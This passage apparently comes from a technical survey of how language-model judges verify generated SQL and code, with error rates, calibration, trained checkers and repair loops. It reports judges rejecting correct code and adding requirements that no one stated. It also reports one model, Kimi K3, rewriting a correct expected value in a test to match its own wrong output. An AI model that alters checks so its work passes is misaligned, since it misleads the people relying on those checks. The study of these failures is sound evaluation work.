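| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8% | 32.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 14.6% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.4% | 13.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 17.7% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge SQL with the same accuracy, but GPT-4o rejects too many correct queries, while Gemini accepts too many wrong ones. Users would notice this difference most, and a team that compared the models only on accuracy would miss it.

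Half the queries in the test set are wrong, which makes strict judges look better than they would on a set with fewer errors. Among 100 queries of which 30 are wrong, GPT-4o would reject about 26 of the wrong ones and about 22 of the correct ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistaken.

The wrong queries here may also be easier to spot than the ones in a self-check, where a model reviews its own SQL. RESDSQL is built on an older and smaller language model, and GPT-4o, which wrote the SQL for CHESS, was the only judge that reviewed its own work. Easier errors could explain part of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results here and in SQLens. The prompts also differed, and the SQLens test used BIRD's labels without first removing faulty reference queries.

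### Faults that judges find and miss

Liu and colleagues sort errors into nine categories by the part of the query that is wrong: columns, tables, values, operators, conditions, functions, clauses, subqueries, and other errors, including those in `DISTINCT` and sort direction. The table compares the earlier figures for naming a missing or wrong stated condition with the same six models' figures for naming other types of error.

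| Error in the query | Share named, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Wrong sort direction | 58–83% |
| Stated condition missing | 36–71% |
| Tables joined on the wrong columns | 24–58% |
| Needed table missing | 23–50% |
| Stated condition wrong | 24–45% |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a sum for an average | 15–37% |
| Wrong column | 19–33% |
| Wrong table | 6–19% |
| Needed subquery missing | 0–12% |
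| `DISTINCT` missing or unnecessary | 0–7% |
| Wrong type of join, such as one that drops unmatched rows | 0% |

Wrong sort direction is the only fault with a higher range than a missing stated condition. A reader can spot both by comparing the question with the query. Whether a query needs `DISTINCT` or a different type of join depends on what the tables contain, such as repeated rows or students with no courses, which the question rarely mentions. As before, a low figure doesn't mean that the judges accepted these queries.

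Errors are also common in filters. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) audits four text-to-SQL models and attributes 129 of 288 semantic errors to wrong filters, 44 to wrong joins and 31 to wrong aggregates. A check that focuses on conditions therefore covers the largest group of errors in that audit, but less than half of the total.

Richardson's results by query feature instead measure how well GPT-4o ranks right queries above wrong ones. The features come from the reference query, and one query can have several.

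| Feature | Questions | Answered correctly | Agreement AUROC | GPT-4o AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 137 | 28% | 0.716 | 0.813 |
| Subquery | 50 | 28% | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| `CASE` (if-then logic) | 63 | 29% | 0.666 | 0.728 |
| `GROUP BY` | 69 | 29% | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| `DISTINCT` | 123 | 32% | 0.584 | 0.639 |
| `ORDER BY` | 163 | 33% | 0.645 | 0.678 |
| More than one table | 636 | 44% | 0.674 | 0.779 |

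GPT-4o is strong on arithmetic, where GPT-4o-mini makes many of its mistakes. BIRD's evidence often gives the formula for a ratio, which the judge can compare with the SQL. GPT-4o is weak on `DISTINCT`, as the judges in NL2SQL-BUGs were. It did worse than agreement only on `GROUP BY`, but about 20 of the 69 queries with `GROUP BY` are correct, which is too few to tell which method is better on that feature.

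### Results with newer judges

The most recent test uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from the second half of 2026. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 755 questions about solar cells using SQL queries on a database of 45,441 devices. They computed the correct answers directly from the database, and 52.6% of Qwen3-14B's answers were correct.

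When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers. With the SQL and up to 50 rows of results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong ones and rejected 24.2% of the right ones. It caught subtle faults, such as an average where the question asked for a median, and a loose text filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with tin-lead ones.

The false acceptance rate is close to an earlier result for Claude Opus 4.8, which identified no error in about 21% of the single-error queries that Lee and colleagues gave it. But some of the judge's mistakes in the solar-cell test reflect rules that appear only in the answer key. For example, the question doesn't specify whether a "two-component" material may include a trace of a third.

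The judge accepted 52.2% of the answers, almost exactly the share that were right, because it made about as many false acceptances as false rejections. A judge can therefore estimate a system's overall accuracy well even when a quarter of its individual verdicts are wrong.

Newer models did much better on the telecom table. On the 200 random queries, Qwen3.6-27B judged 196 correctly and had a kappa of 94, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 93. This task was easier because it used a single table and the queries had already passed a comparison between several models' answers. Results also changed when the same judges checked queries for another database. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 1.6% of the correct queries in the labelled telecom set, but it wrongly rejected 7.5% of the 106 reference queries for BIRD's financial database.

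### Turning a judge's score into a probability

Richardson had the OpenAI judges answer YES or NO and used the probability of YES as the score. Anthropic does not reveal such probabilities, so Claude had to give a number from 0 to 100. When an OpenAI judge gave a number instead, its AUROC was 0.709. All the prompts requested only a verdict, so the study may understate how well judges perform when they reason first.

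Neither kind of score works as a probability without adjustment. Both judges were overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.319 for GPT-4o and 0.210 for Claude. If GPT-4o overrated the queries at every score level, its average score was about 77%, while 45% of the queries were correct.

The remedy is to fit a formula on queries with known labels. For scores *s₁* and *s₂* from two judges, logistic regression estimates

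$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2)}},$$

choosing the three values of *b* that best match the labels. Richardson fitted them on one part of the data and tested them on another, which reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

Most of that improvement probably comes from the fitting rather than the second provider, because the study compares a fitted pair with unfitted single judges. A team with one judge can fit its scores the same way. This corrects the probabilities but leaves the ranking unchanged, so only a better or additional judge raises the AUROC. The fit also goes out of date when the generator changes. If a formula was fitted to a generator that is right 45% of the time, it will underestimate the chance that a query is correct when the new generator is right 80% of the time.

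### Trained checkers on familiar and unfamiliar databases

A small model trained on labelled queries can replace the call to a large judge. Richardson trained four such checkers on 6,400 queries and tested each on new queries for the same databases. Richardson also tested each checker on a database left out of its training, repeated this for every database, and averaged the results.

| Checker | Familiar databases | Unseen databases |
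|---|---|---|
| Classifier on simple features, such as agreement | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small text-reading model | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o without training | – | 0.710 |

The trained checkers match GPT-4o's overall score of 0.770 on familiar databases but fall below it on unseen ones. Richardson concludes that the checkers learn patterns specific to particular databases instead of a general way to compare SQL with a question.

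The drop may look larger than it is because of a change in how AUROC is calculated. GPT-4o was never trained on any of these databases, but its AUROC also falls, from 0.770 to 0.710, when Richardson calculates it separately for each database and averages the results. A checker can score higher on a single ranking of all queries if its scores reflect which databases are harder, but this doesn't help when each database is ranked separately. The gap on unseen databases is therefore about 0.04 to 0.05 when AUROC is calculated the same way.

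Attempts to close the gap had little effect. Adding 20 Spider databases to the training raised the AUROC to 0.682, but training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger judge's written reasons lowered it to 0.564. A checker trained on BIRD scored 0.713 on Spider, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.712, so the untrained judge may not score higher on every dataset.

Training on more databases doesn't guarantee a good judge either. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) describes GradeSQL, which samples several queries per question, labels them and trains a model to score them, so that a system can pick the highest-scoring candidate. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version, trained on BIRD, on 1,521 queries from 11 unseen BIRD databases and found an AUROC of 0.583.

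Their own checker reached 0.645. It uses GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to answer fixed questions about each query, such as whether the grouping fits, and adds facts about the SQL's structure. Seven small decision trees, trained on 2,000 labelled queries, turn these 67 features into a probability. The most influential features include whether the SQL contains `DISTINCT`, `LIMIT` or an aggregate. These may be signs of a difficult question more than of a mistake, since Richardson's generator also did badly on questions that need `DISTINCT`.

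GradeSQL rejected 37% of BIRD's reference queries, and TraceSQL rejected 40%. Some of the reference queries are faulty, but the test doesn't show whether those are the ones the checkers rejected.

### Dedicated tokens for error types

ErrorLLM, the trained detector by Hong and colleagues, identifies the type of error instead of giving a single score. To build it, they added new tokens to the fixed vocabulary that CodeS-7B, a language model specialised in SQL, uses for its output. Twelve of these tokens stand for error types, such as "table missing" or "condition missing", and another stands for "no error".

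A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. A new token has no learned embedding, so the team started each one at the average for related words. For error type *i*, with a set *Wᵢ* of related words,

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i}\mathbf{e}_w.$$

The embedding for the "no error" token, for instance, starts as the average of the embeddings for "correct" and "SQL". Training then adjusts the new embeddings and a small set of added weights, but doesn't change the embeddings of the original vocabulary.

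To check a query, the system works through three steps:

1. Fixed rules look for plain faults, such as a query that fails to run or a filter on a value that the column never contains.
2. CodeS-7B receives the question, the SQL, the query's grammatical structure, the links between the question's words and the schema, the execution result and whatever the rules found.
3. The model outputs one or more error tokens, or the "no error" token. The software sets the probability of every ordinary token to zero and rescales the rest.

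In the employees example, suppose the model gives "condition missing" a probability of 0.30 and "no error" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over ordinary words. After rescaling, the first two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, so the detector reports a missing condition.

The detector correctly classified 81.2% of GPT-4o's queries for BIRD's development set. Based on the precision and recall given earlier, its false acceptance rate works out to 24% and its false rejection rate to 15%, or an AUROC of about 0.81. SQLFixAgent, the strongest prompted method in the comparison, divides reviewing and rewriting a query among several model calls. Its false acceptance rate was 29% and its false rejection rate was 17%.

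Nearly all of the detector's ability to catch wrong queries comes from its trained model. The rules alone never rejected a correct query but caught only 6.5% of the wrong ones. Replacing the grammatical structure with plain text lowered F1 by 5.7 points, and allowing ordinary tokens in the output lowered it by 4.4. On NL2SQL-BUGs, the detector named errors about as well as much larger models did in seven of the nine categories. It scored zero on operator and subquery errors because none of its twelve error types corresponds to them, though it may still reject such queries and label the error as another type.

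ErrorLLM's detector was trained on BIRD's training databases, and the development databases were new to it, so its result is hard to reconcile with those of the other trained checkers. Training on named error types may teach a model more than training on right-or-wrong labels, and the links between the question and the schema may help it with new databases. Removing those links lowered F1 by 4.6 points, but the published experiments don't include a version trained only on right-or-wrong labels. GradeSQL and TraceSQL were also tested on a different set of generated queries. Testing all three on the same queries would show how much of ErrorLLM's advantage comes from its method.

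## What studies of other generated code show about model judges

Researchers have also tested model judges on Python and Java programs and on formal specifications. Researchers can run a program on many inputs with known outputs, so these studies depend less on a single comparison of results than most SQL studies do. As with SQL, the judges reject some correct work and accept some wrong work, and the prompt strongly affects which mistake is more common.

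### Rejecting correct code

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models a task description and a correct Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used more than 700 tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model accepted as correct.

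| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 52% | 59% | 78% |
| Yes or no, then explain | 22% | 57% | 70% |
| Yes or no, then explain and fix | 11% | 53% | 67% |
| List the obligations, then audit each one | 72% | 68% | 83% |
| Describe required and actual behaviour, then compare | 85% | 74% | 78% |

The fourth prompt is close to an evidence-violation check. It raised all three judges' scores on HumanEval but lowered GPT-4o's score on MBPP from 64% to 48%. Every program in the study was correct, so a judge that accepted every program would have scored 100%, and the prompts that raised scores might also lead judges to accept more incorrect programs.

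In a follow-up that pairs each correct program with a buggy one, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of error. These are the false acceptance and false rejection rates on HumanEval:

| Judge | Yes or no | Then explain | Then explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% / 26% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% / 26% | 7% / 23% | 5% / 34% |
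| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% / 26% | 1% / 34% | 1% / 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7% / 36% | 15% / 31% | 5% / 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% / 57% | 7% / 87% | 6% / 84% |

Asking judges for an explanation had mixed effects, but asking for a fix as well raised every judge's false rejection rate on every benchmark. On MBPP, GPT-4o made 19 false acceptances and 184 false rejections under the yes-or-no prompt. When it also had to give an explanation and a fix, it made almost no false acceptances but 451 false rejections.

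The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the change. Under the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study but 26% in the 2026 study. Some of the rejections may also be fair, since a short task description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one.

Jin and Chen call the pattern overcorrection. They say that a model that has to explain and repair a program starts by assuming something is wrong with it. Their prompt asks for the verdict first, so the explanation probably came too late to influence it. The request to explain and repair is more likely the cause, perhaps because the prompt asks for further work only if the verdict is "no".

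Both prompts that did better in 2025 put the analysis before the verdict. Reasoning first also helped in the telecom audit, where it made GPT-4o-mini much less likely to reject correct queries, though more likely to accept wrong ones.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the judge gave. In 48% of them, the judge reported faulty logic in the program, often without an example that would show the fault. In another 14%, it added a requirement that the task did not state. In 13%, it reported an error at a boundary (such as `<` where `<=` was needed), and in 12%, it misread the description.

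The quotation rule for evidence-violation checks mainly addresses the 14%. A vague claim about logic needs a different test, and Jin and Chen suggest requiring the judge to supply an input on which the program fails. For SQL, the input could be a few rows of data, such as an inactive salesperson earning 40,000, and the database could then run the query on them.

Their own remedy uses the judge's proposed fix. When a judge rejects a program and offers a fix, software runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. What happens next depends on the results:

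- If both versions pass and behave alike, or only the original passes, the verdict changes to "accept".
- If only the fixed version passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the judge gets up to two more attempts.

This reduced the average false rejection rate across the five judges from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. No judge's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. However, much of the improvement probably comes from the benchmark's tests, which a live checker doesn't have.

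A weaker version would still be possible for SQL: running the query with and without the disputed condition and comparing the results. Suppose a judge rejects the correct employees query because it lacks `salary IS NOT NULL`. The query returns the same average with or without that condition, whatever the table contains, so the objection can be ignored. The comparison needs several invented databases, because two different queries can return the same result on one database by coincidence. If the results differ, the comparison doesn't show which query is right.

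### Accepting wrong code

A formal specification states in logic which inputs a program may receive and which outputs are correct, so a tool can prove that the program obeys it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems.

Some of the errors closely resemble missing conditions in SQL. One problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of a given formula. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, wrote a specification that required a valid rectangle but not the smallest value. For another problem, its specification should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor but only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6.

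GPT-5.3-Codex then judged 527 of its own specifications, using the problem statement and a few example tests. It accepted 49 of the 191 faulty ones (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 sound ones (8%). Keeping only the specifications it accepted would reduce the faulty share from 36% to 14%.

These error rates are equivalent to an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct check of SQL. Cleaner labels may explain part of the gap. Each of the 191 faulty specifications fails at least one concrete test, and many of the tests come from contestants trying to break each other's programs. The tests may have missed faults in some of the 336, so a few of the 26 rejections may have been justified.

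Older judges did much worse on ordinary code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions for tasks from the CoderEval benchmark. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python ones. It also rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. These rates give AUROCs of 0.61 for Java and 0.56 for Python.

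The team read a sample of the misjudgements by all eight models. In a third of the false rejections, the judge had criticised code that wasn't in the function or said the function failed a requirement that it actually met. The automatic quotation check described earlier would discard objections to code that doesn't exist.

Crupi and colleagues also planted bugs in 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted. Each judge then rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, compared with GPT-4-turbo's 50% and 65% for real mistakes. This supports the earlier warning that deleted conditions may be easier for a checker to detect than a generator's own errors.

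But the judges also rejected many harmless edits. When the researchers renamed a variable or rewrote a loop in an equivalent form, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions it had accepted before the edits. Some of its success with planted bugs may come from rejecting altered code in general. A team that tests a SQL checker by deleting conditions from queries can control for this by also testing harmless edits, such as swapping two conditions joined by `AND`.

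### Judging the output without the code

A judge that reads the code may follow the code's logic instead of the requirement. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, give the example of a coin game in which Alice moves first and should win. The program under test gets this wrong, but the judge followed the program's logic through an example, concluded that Bob wins, and accepted the program.

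Their method, TRAILS, hides the code from the judge:

1. A model lists scenarios from the task description and writes inputs for each one.
2. Software runs the program on those inputs.
3. The judge sees the description, one input and the program's output, and decides whether the output is right.
4. The program passes if the judge approves enough of the outputs. A threshold of 80% worked best overall.

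The study measured the correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. TRAILS raised this correlation from 0.46–0.61 to 0.51–0.66 on one benchmark and from 0.19–0.33 to 0.25–0.43 on a harder one, using three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. The gains may be slightly inflated, because Tambon and Papadakis compared thresholds on the same data. TRAILS used 12 to 22 times as many tokens as a judge that read the code and reasoned step by step.

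TRAILS discards any input that crashes the program, so it misses bugs that always cause a crash. This matters less for SQL, where the concern is queries that run.

In the employees example, the judge would see the question, the evidence, the three rows and the answer 50,000. Without reading any SQL, it could notice that this average includes Cal, who is inactive. In a synthetic-data check, by contrast, the model works out the expected answer before it sees a result. Tambon and Papadakis did not test SQL, and the telecom audit gives reason for caution. Its original judge rejected correct queries because it mistook valid codes for errors, so the evidence would have to explain every code in the rows.

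### Why a model may miss its own mistakes

A model that checks its own work can repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong solutions for 200 contest problems and found that programs by the same model tended to fail the same tests. Mistakes were more varied among human programmers and among several models combined.

Still, a model can recognise some of its mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own programs more accurately on the hardest problems than on medium ones, but most of its solutions to the hardest problems were wrong, so rejecting programs more readily would also have raised its accuracy there.

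Newer models can still make the same error in their code and in the check on it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (November 2026) examined engineering simulations for which models wrote both the code and the tests. In 71 cases, or 28.5% of the failed self-checks, the code and the reference calculation shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. In one of them, Kimi K3, a 2026 model, replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. The same could happen in a synthetic-data check if one model misreads "active" both when it writes the query and when it works out the expected answer.

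A model might also judge its own output more leniently. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model's own answers may deserve higher scores, so measuring this bias requires a standard of correctness. Crupi and colleagues compared models' verdicts with test results and found almost no self-preference. Only GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code, and the effect was negligible.

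The judges treated human-written code more harshly. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall. Part of the gap may come from difficulty, since the human-written functions included solutions to tasks that no model solved. The gap is another reason to measure a SQL checker's false rejection rate on the generator's own queries instead of on human-written reference queries.

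### What a fresh context changes

Where code appears in a conversation can affect a model's rating of it more than who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software projects and rate how likely each was to be correct. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single answer.

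The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches, and longer reasoning did not reliably prevent it. An AUROC of 0.99 is far above what other studies of judges report, so the differences between the three set-ups are more informative than the scores.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar "blind spot", in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from someone else. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction removed most of the blind spot, which suggests that the model could have found the errors.

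In Khullar and colleagues' tests, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect of labels when ten models scored sets of story constraints. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Leaving the author's name out of a checking prompt has no drawback.

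A checker tested on stored queries in fresh prompts may perform worse in use than in the test if it then runs in the conversation that produced the SQL.

Starting a new conversation does not always measurably improve a model's reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Reviews by the same model had an average F1 of 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Song's earlier report on the same material, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found a clear advantage for the new conversation. The later analysis averaged several rounds of reviews and excluded a batch of records of uncertain origin.

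Asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%, significantly lower than the F1 of a fresh review. The fresh reviewer also worked without the original request, which a SQL checker can't do.

### What a different model changes

Song also compared pairs of reviews, all in fresh conversations:

| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 43% |
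| GPT-5.4 twice (29 of the 30 items) | 52% |
| One review by each | 57% |

A Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews did (95% interval 7 to 22). But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Richardson also saw a gain from combining judges from two providers on SQL, but it is unclear whether that gain came from mixing providers or from one judge being better.

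A different model isn't always a better reviewer. On the code modules alone, a fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher F1 (41%) than GPT-5.4's reviews (30% to 37%). The experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion because it included only ten code modules, the errors were planted, and a program matched findings to errors without a manual check.

A new judge also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models to such gaps. In 136 of these, the model flagged a real feature or tool as non-existent. A SQL judge could make the same mistake with a function that only one database product supports.

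Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, testing 37 models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured a checker's "gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the earlier example of 100 queries, 63 of the 75 accepted queries were correct (84%), compared with 70 of all 100 (70%), so the gain is 14 percentage points.

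Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when it checked those of a different model family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training a model to reason made it gain less from checking its own answers but more from checking other families' answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work while solving the problem, so another pass adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% of solutions from two older families.

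Models from different companies share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Song notes that on one leaderboard in that study, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. If that continues, using a judge from a second provider will help less than it does now.

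### Where SQL differs from other code

SQL is usually short and declarative, stating what the result should be and leaving the steps to the database. A judge has no loops to trace, so the closest comparison is with formal specifications, which also consist of conditions. Writing conditions seems to be a separate skill from programming. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write correct Python for 153 of the 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification. A generator that gets better at programming may therefore still leave out conditions in SQL.

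In ordinary code, too, judges explain missing logic better than other faults. When judges in Jin and Chen's 2026 study correctly rejected a buggy program, they named the right type of fault in 81% of cases where logic was missing, but in only 47% where an operator was wrong. This fits the NL2SQL-BUGs results, in which a missing stated condition was among the faults that models named most often. Some of the 81% may come from a habit of reporting missing logic, since one judge described a wrong constant that way.

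A SQL judge often lacks facts about the data, as the missed `DISTINCT` errors showed. Judges of other code have a similar problem when a function relies on code elsewhere in the project. Crupi and colleagues attributed 32% of the false acceptances they examined to this kind of missing context. But the judges did no better on functions that needed no outside code, so context alone would not have made them reliable.

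Some judges also overcorrect when checking SQL. Five of the six models tested on NL2SQL-BUGs rejected 31% to 39% of the correct queries, close to the rates for Python under the yes-or-no prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 6% in the test by Alrashed and colleagues. None of these SQL tests isolates the effect of asking for a fix. Until one does, it is safer to ask for the verdict in one call and a corrected query in another.

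## Acting on the verdict: repair, abstain or ask

When a checker rejects a query, the system can have a model rewrite it, withhold the answer, or ask the user about the part in doubt. Checkers sometimes reject correct queries. When that happens, a rewrite may break the query and withholding loses a correct answer, while asking takes a little of the user's time.

### Asking a model to debug its own query

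The simplest form of repair is self-reflection. The model receives the schema, some stored values and the query, with an instruction to debug it, but no indication of where the fault is or whether there is one. Gong and colleagues tried this on the BIRD queries from their detection tests, right and wrong ones together, and compared it with the guided repair in SQLens:

| Generator | Right before repair | Self-reflection: fixed / broken | Guided repair: fixed / broken |
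|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 850 of 1,439 | 22 / 21 | 66 / 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 545 of 1,380 | 233 / 24 | 303 / 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 903 of 1,504 | 39 / 27 | 78 / 18 |
| CHESS | 1,037 of 1,527 | 23 / 11 | 40 / 12 |

Self-reflection produced a net gain of one correct answer on the basic prompt's queries. It did much better on DIN-SQL's queries because they were so poor to begin with. Only 39% were right, and nearly half of the wrong ones had a filter that matched no rows, which is easy to detect by running the query. Only 8% of the wrong queries from MAC-SQL and 11% of those from CHESS had that fault.

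Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review each of its 800 BIRD queries once, revise it if necessary and state its confidence in the result. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, a gain of about 14 questions. The model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 99% of the revised queries, although more than half of them were wrong. A system therefore has to check a revised query like any other and can't rely on the model's stated confidence.

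Whether repair pays off also depends on how good the generator already is. Suppose a repair step fixes a share *f* of the wrong queries and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. If a share *a* of the queries are right to begin with, repair raises accuracy only when

$$(1-a)f > ab, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad a < \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

On the basic prompt's queries, self-reflection fixed 3.7% of the wrong ones and broke 2.5% of the right ones. At those rates, it stops helping once about 60% of queries are right, and 59% already were. Guided repair fixed 11.2% and broke 1.9%, so it stops helping at about 86%. If those rates held for a generator that is right 95% of the time, even guided repair would break more queries than it fixed.

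### Telling the model what to fix

In SQLens, each signal that fires produces an error report. The report explains the signal, lists the suspect clauses, gives an instruction for correcting them and rates the system's confidence. Repair then works through four steps:

1. A model picks the most serious error from the reports.
2. A model rewrites the query to fix that one error, and a parser checks the grammar.
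3. The detector runs again on the new query, and the process repeats until no signals remain or the system reaches a limit on rounds.
4. A model called the auditor compares the final query with the original and keeps the one that better fits the question.

The rewriting model fixed more queries when it handled one error at a time. It fixed 66 of the basic prompt's queries and broke 16, compared with 47 fixed and 17 broken when it received all the reports at once.

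The auditor was less clearly useful. Without it, repair fixed 72 of the basic prompt's queries and broke 19. Adding it prevented three of those breakages but lost six of the fixes. On MAC-SQL's queries, it prevented three breakages and lost no fixes. The auditor is therefore worth keeping for MAC-SQL, but for the basic prompt it is worth keeping only if breaking a query is more than twice as bad as missing a fix.

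Gong and colleagues also tested repairs of MAC-SQL's queries based on one signal at a time. Repairs based on the evidence-violation signal fixed nine queries and broke one, the best net result among the model-based signals they tested. Repairs based on the overall self-check fixed ten and broke three.

The detection figures help explain the difference. The evidence-violation signal flagged about 31 queries, 27 of them wrong, and repair fixed a third of the wrong ones. The self-check flagged about 72, 47 of them wrong, and repair fixed about a fifth of those. An objection such as "the evidence requires `gender = 'F'`" nearly specifies the correction, whereas "this query is incorrect" leaves the model to find the fault again. These counts are small, though, and nine fixes among 1,504 queries is a gain of only 0.6 percentage points.

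A precise report does not guarantee a repair either. Gong and colleagues found cases where SQLens identified the error and gave suitable advice, but the model failed to apply it.

Repairing a query until the checker accepts it carries a further risk, because each wrong rewrite is another chance for a wrong query to pass. If the checker accepts 40% of wrong queries, as in the earlier example, and judges each one independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of three wrong rewrites is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. It is safer to allow one or two attempts and then withhold the answer.

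### Repairs that drop a condition

A rewrite can remove a correct condition from the original query. PV-SQL's repairs did this in 8.71% of cases. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks such rewrites.

In their main example, the user wants the district ID for the account associated with order 33333. The generated query uses `order` as a table name without the quotation marks that a SQL keyword needs, and it requests a column from the `account` table without including that table. Software adds the quotation marks, and a model then adds the missing `JOIN` but drops `WHERE order_id = 33333`. The new query runs, but it also returns districts for other orders' accounts. A repair loop that relies on the database's error messages would stop there, because the query no longer produces any.

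Post-SQLFix first breaks the query into its parts, such as output columns, tables, joins, filters and grouping. It then tests these parts against fixed rules, and each violation permits only certain edits. The software accepts a rewrite only if it meets four conditions:

- It violates fewer rules than the previous version.
- It does not bring back a violation that an earlier repair removed.
- It changes only the parts that the permitted edits cover.
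- It keeps everything else.

In the example, the model was permitted only to add a table and a join. Its first rewrite also emptied the list of filters, so the software rejected it and returned the reason to the model. The second rewrite kept the filter and passed.

Across 308 repaired queries, this monitor caught up to 77 violations of its conditions. Removing it lowered accuracy on BIRD from 52.9% to 52.0%, or about 13 questions.

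In the same experiment, making queries run often did not make them correct. TA-SQL, a text-to-SQL system, generated the queries with a 7-billion-parameter model. Post-SQLFix reduced the number that failed to run from 306 to 16, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 107. Most of the 290 repaired queries therefore still gave a wrong answer, but no longer produced an error message to warn the user.

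Post-SQLFix can't detect a missing filter because its rules check the SQL against the schema and the database's SQL dialect, without using the question. For example, one rule requires every column to exist in one of the query's tables, and another requires known links between those tables. The employees query without the status filter satisfies all of the published rules, so the software returns it unchanged.

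The monitor could even prevent the omission from being fixed. Suppose the query also misspelt the salary column, and the model corrected the spelling and added `status = 'A'` in the same rewrite. Under the published conditions, the monitor would reject this correct query because a spelling repair does not permit a new filter. Guo and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover what the user meant.

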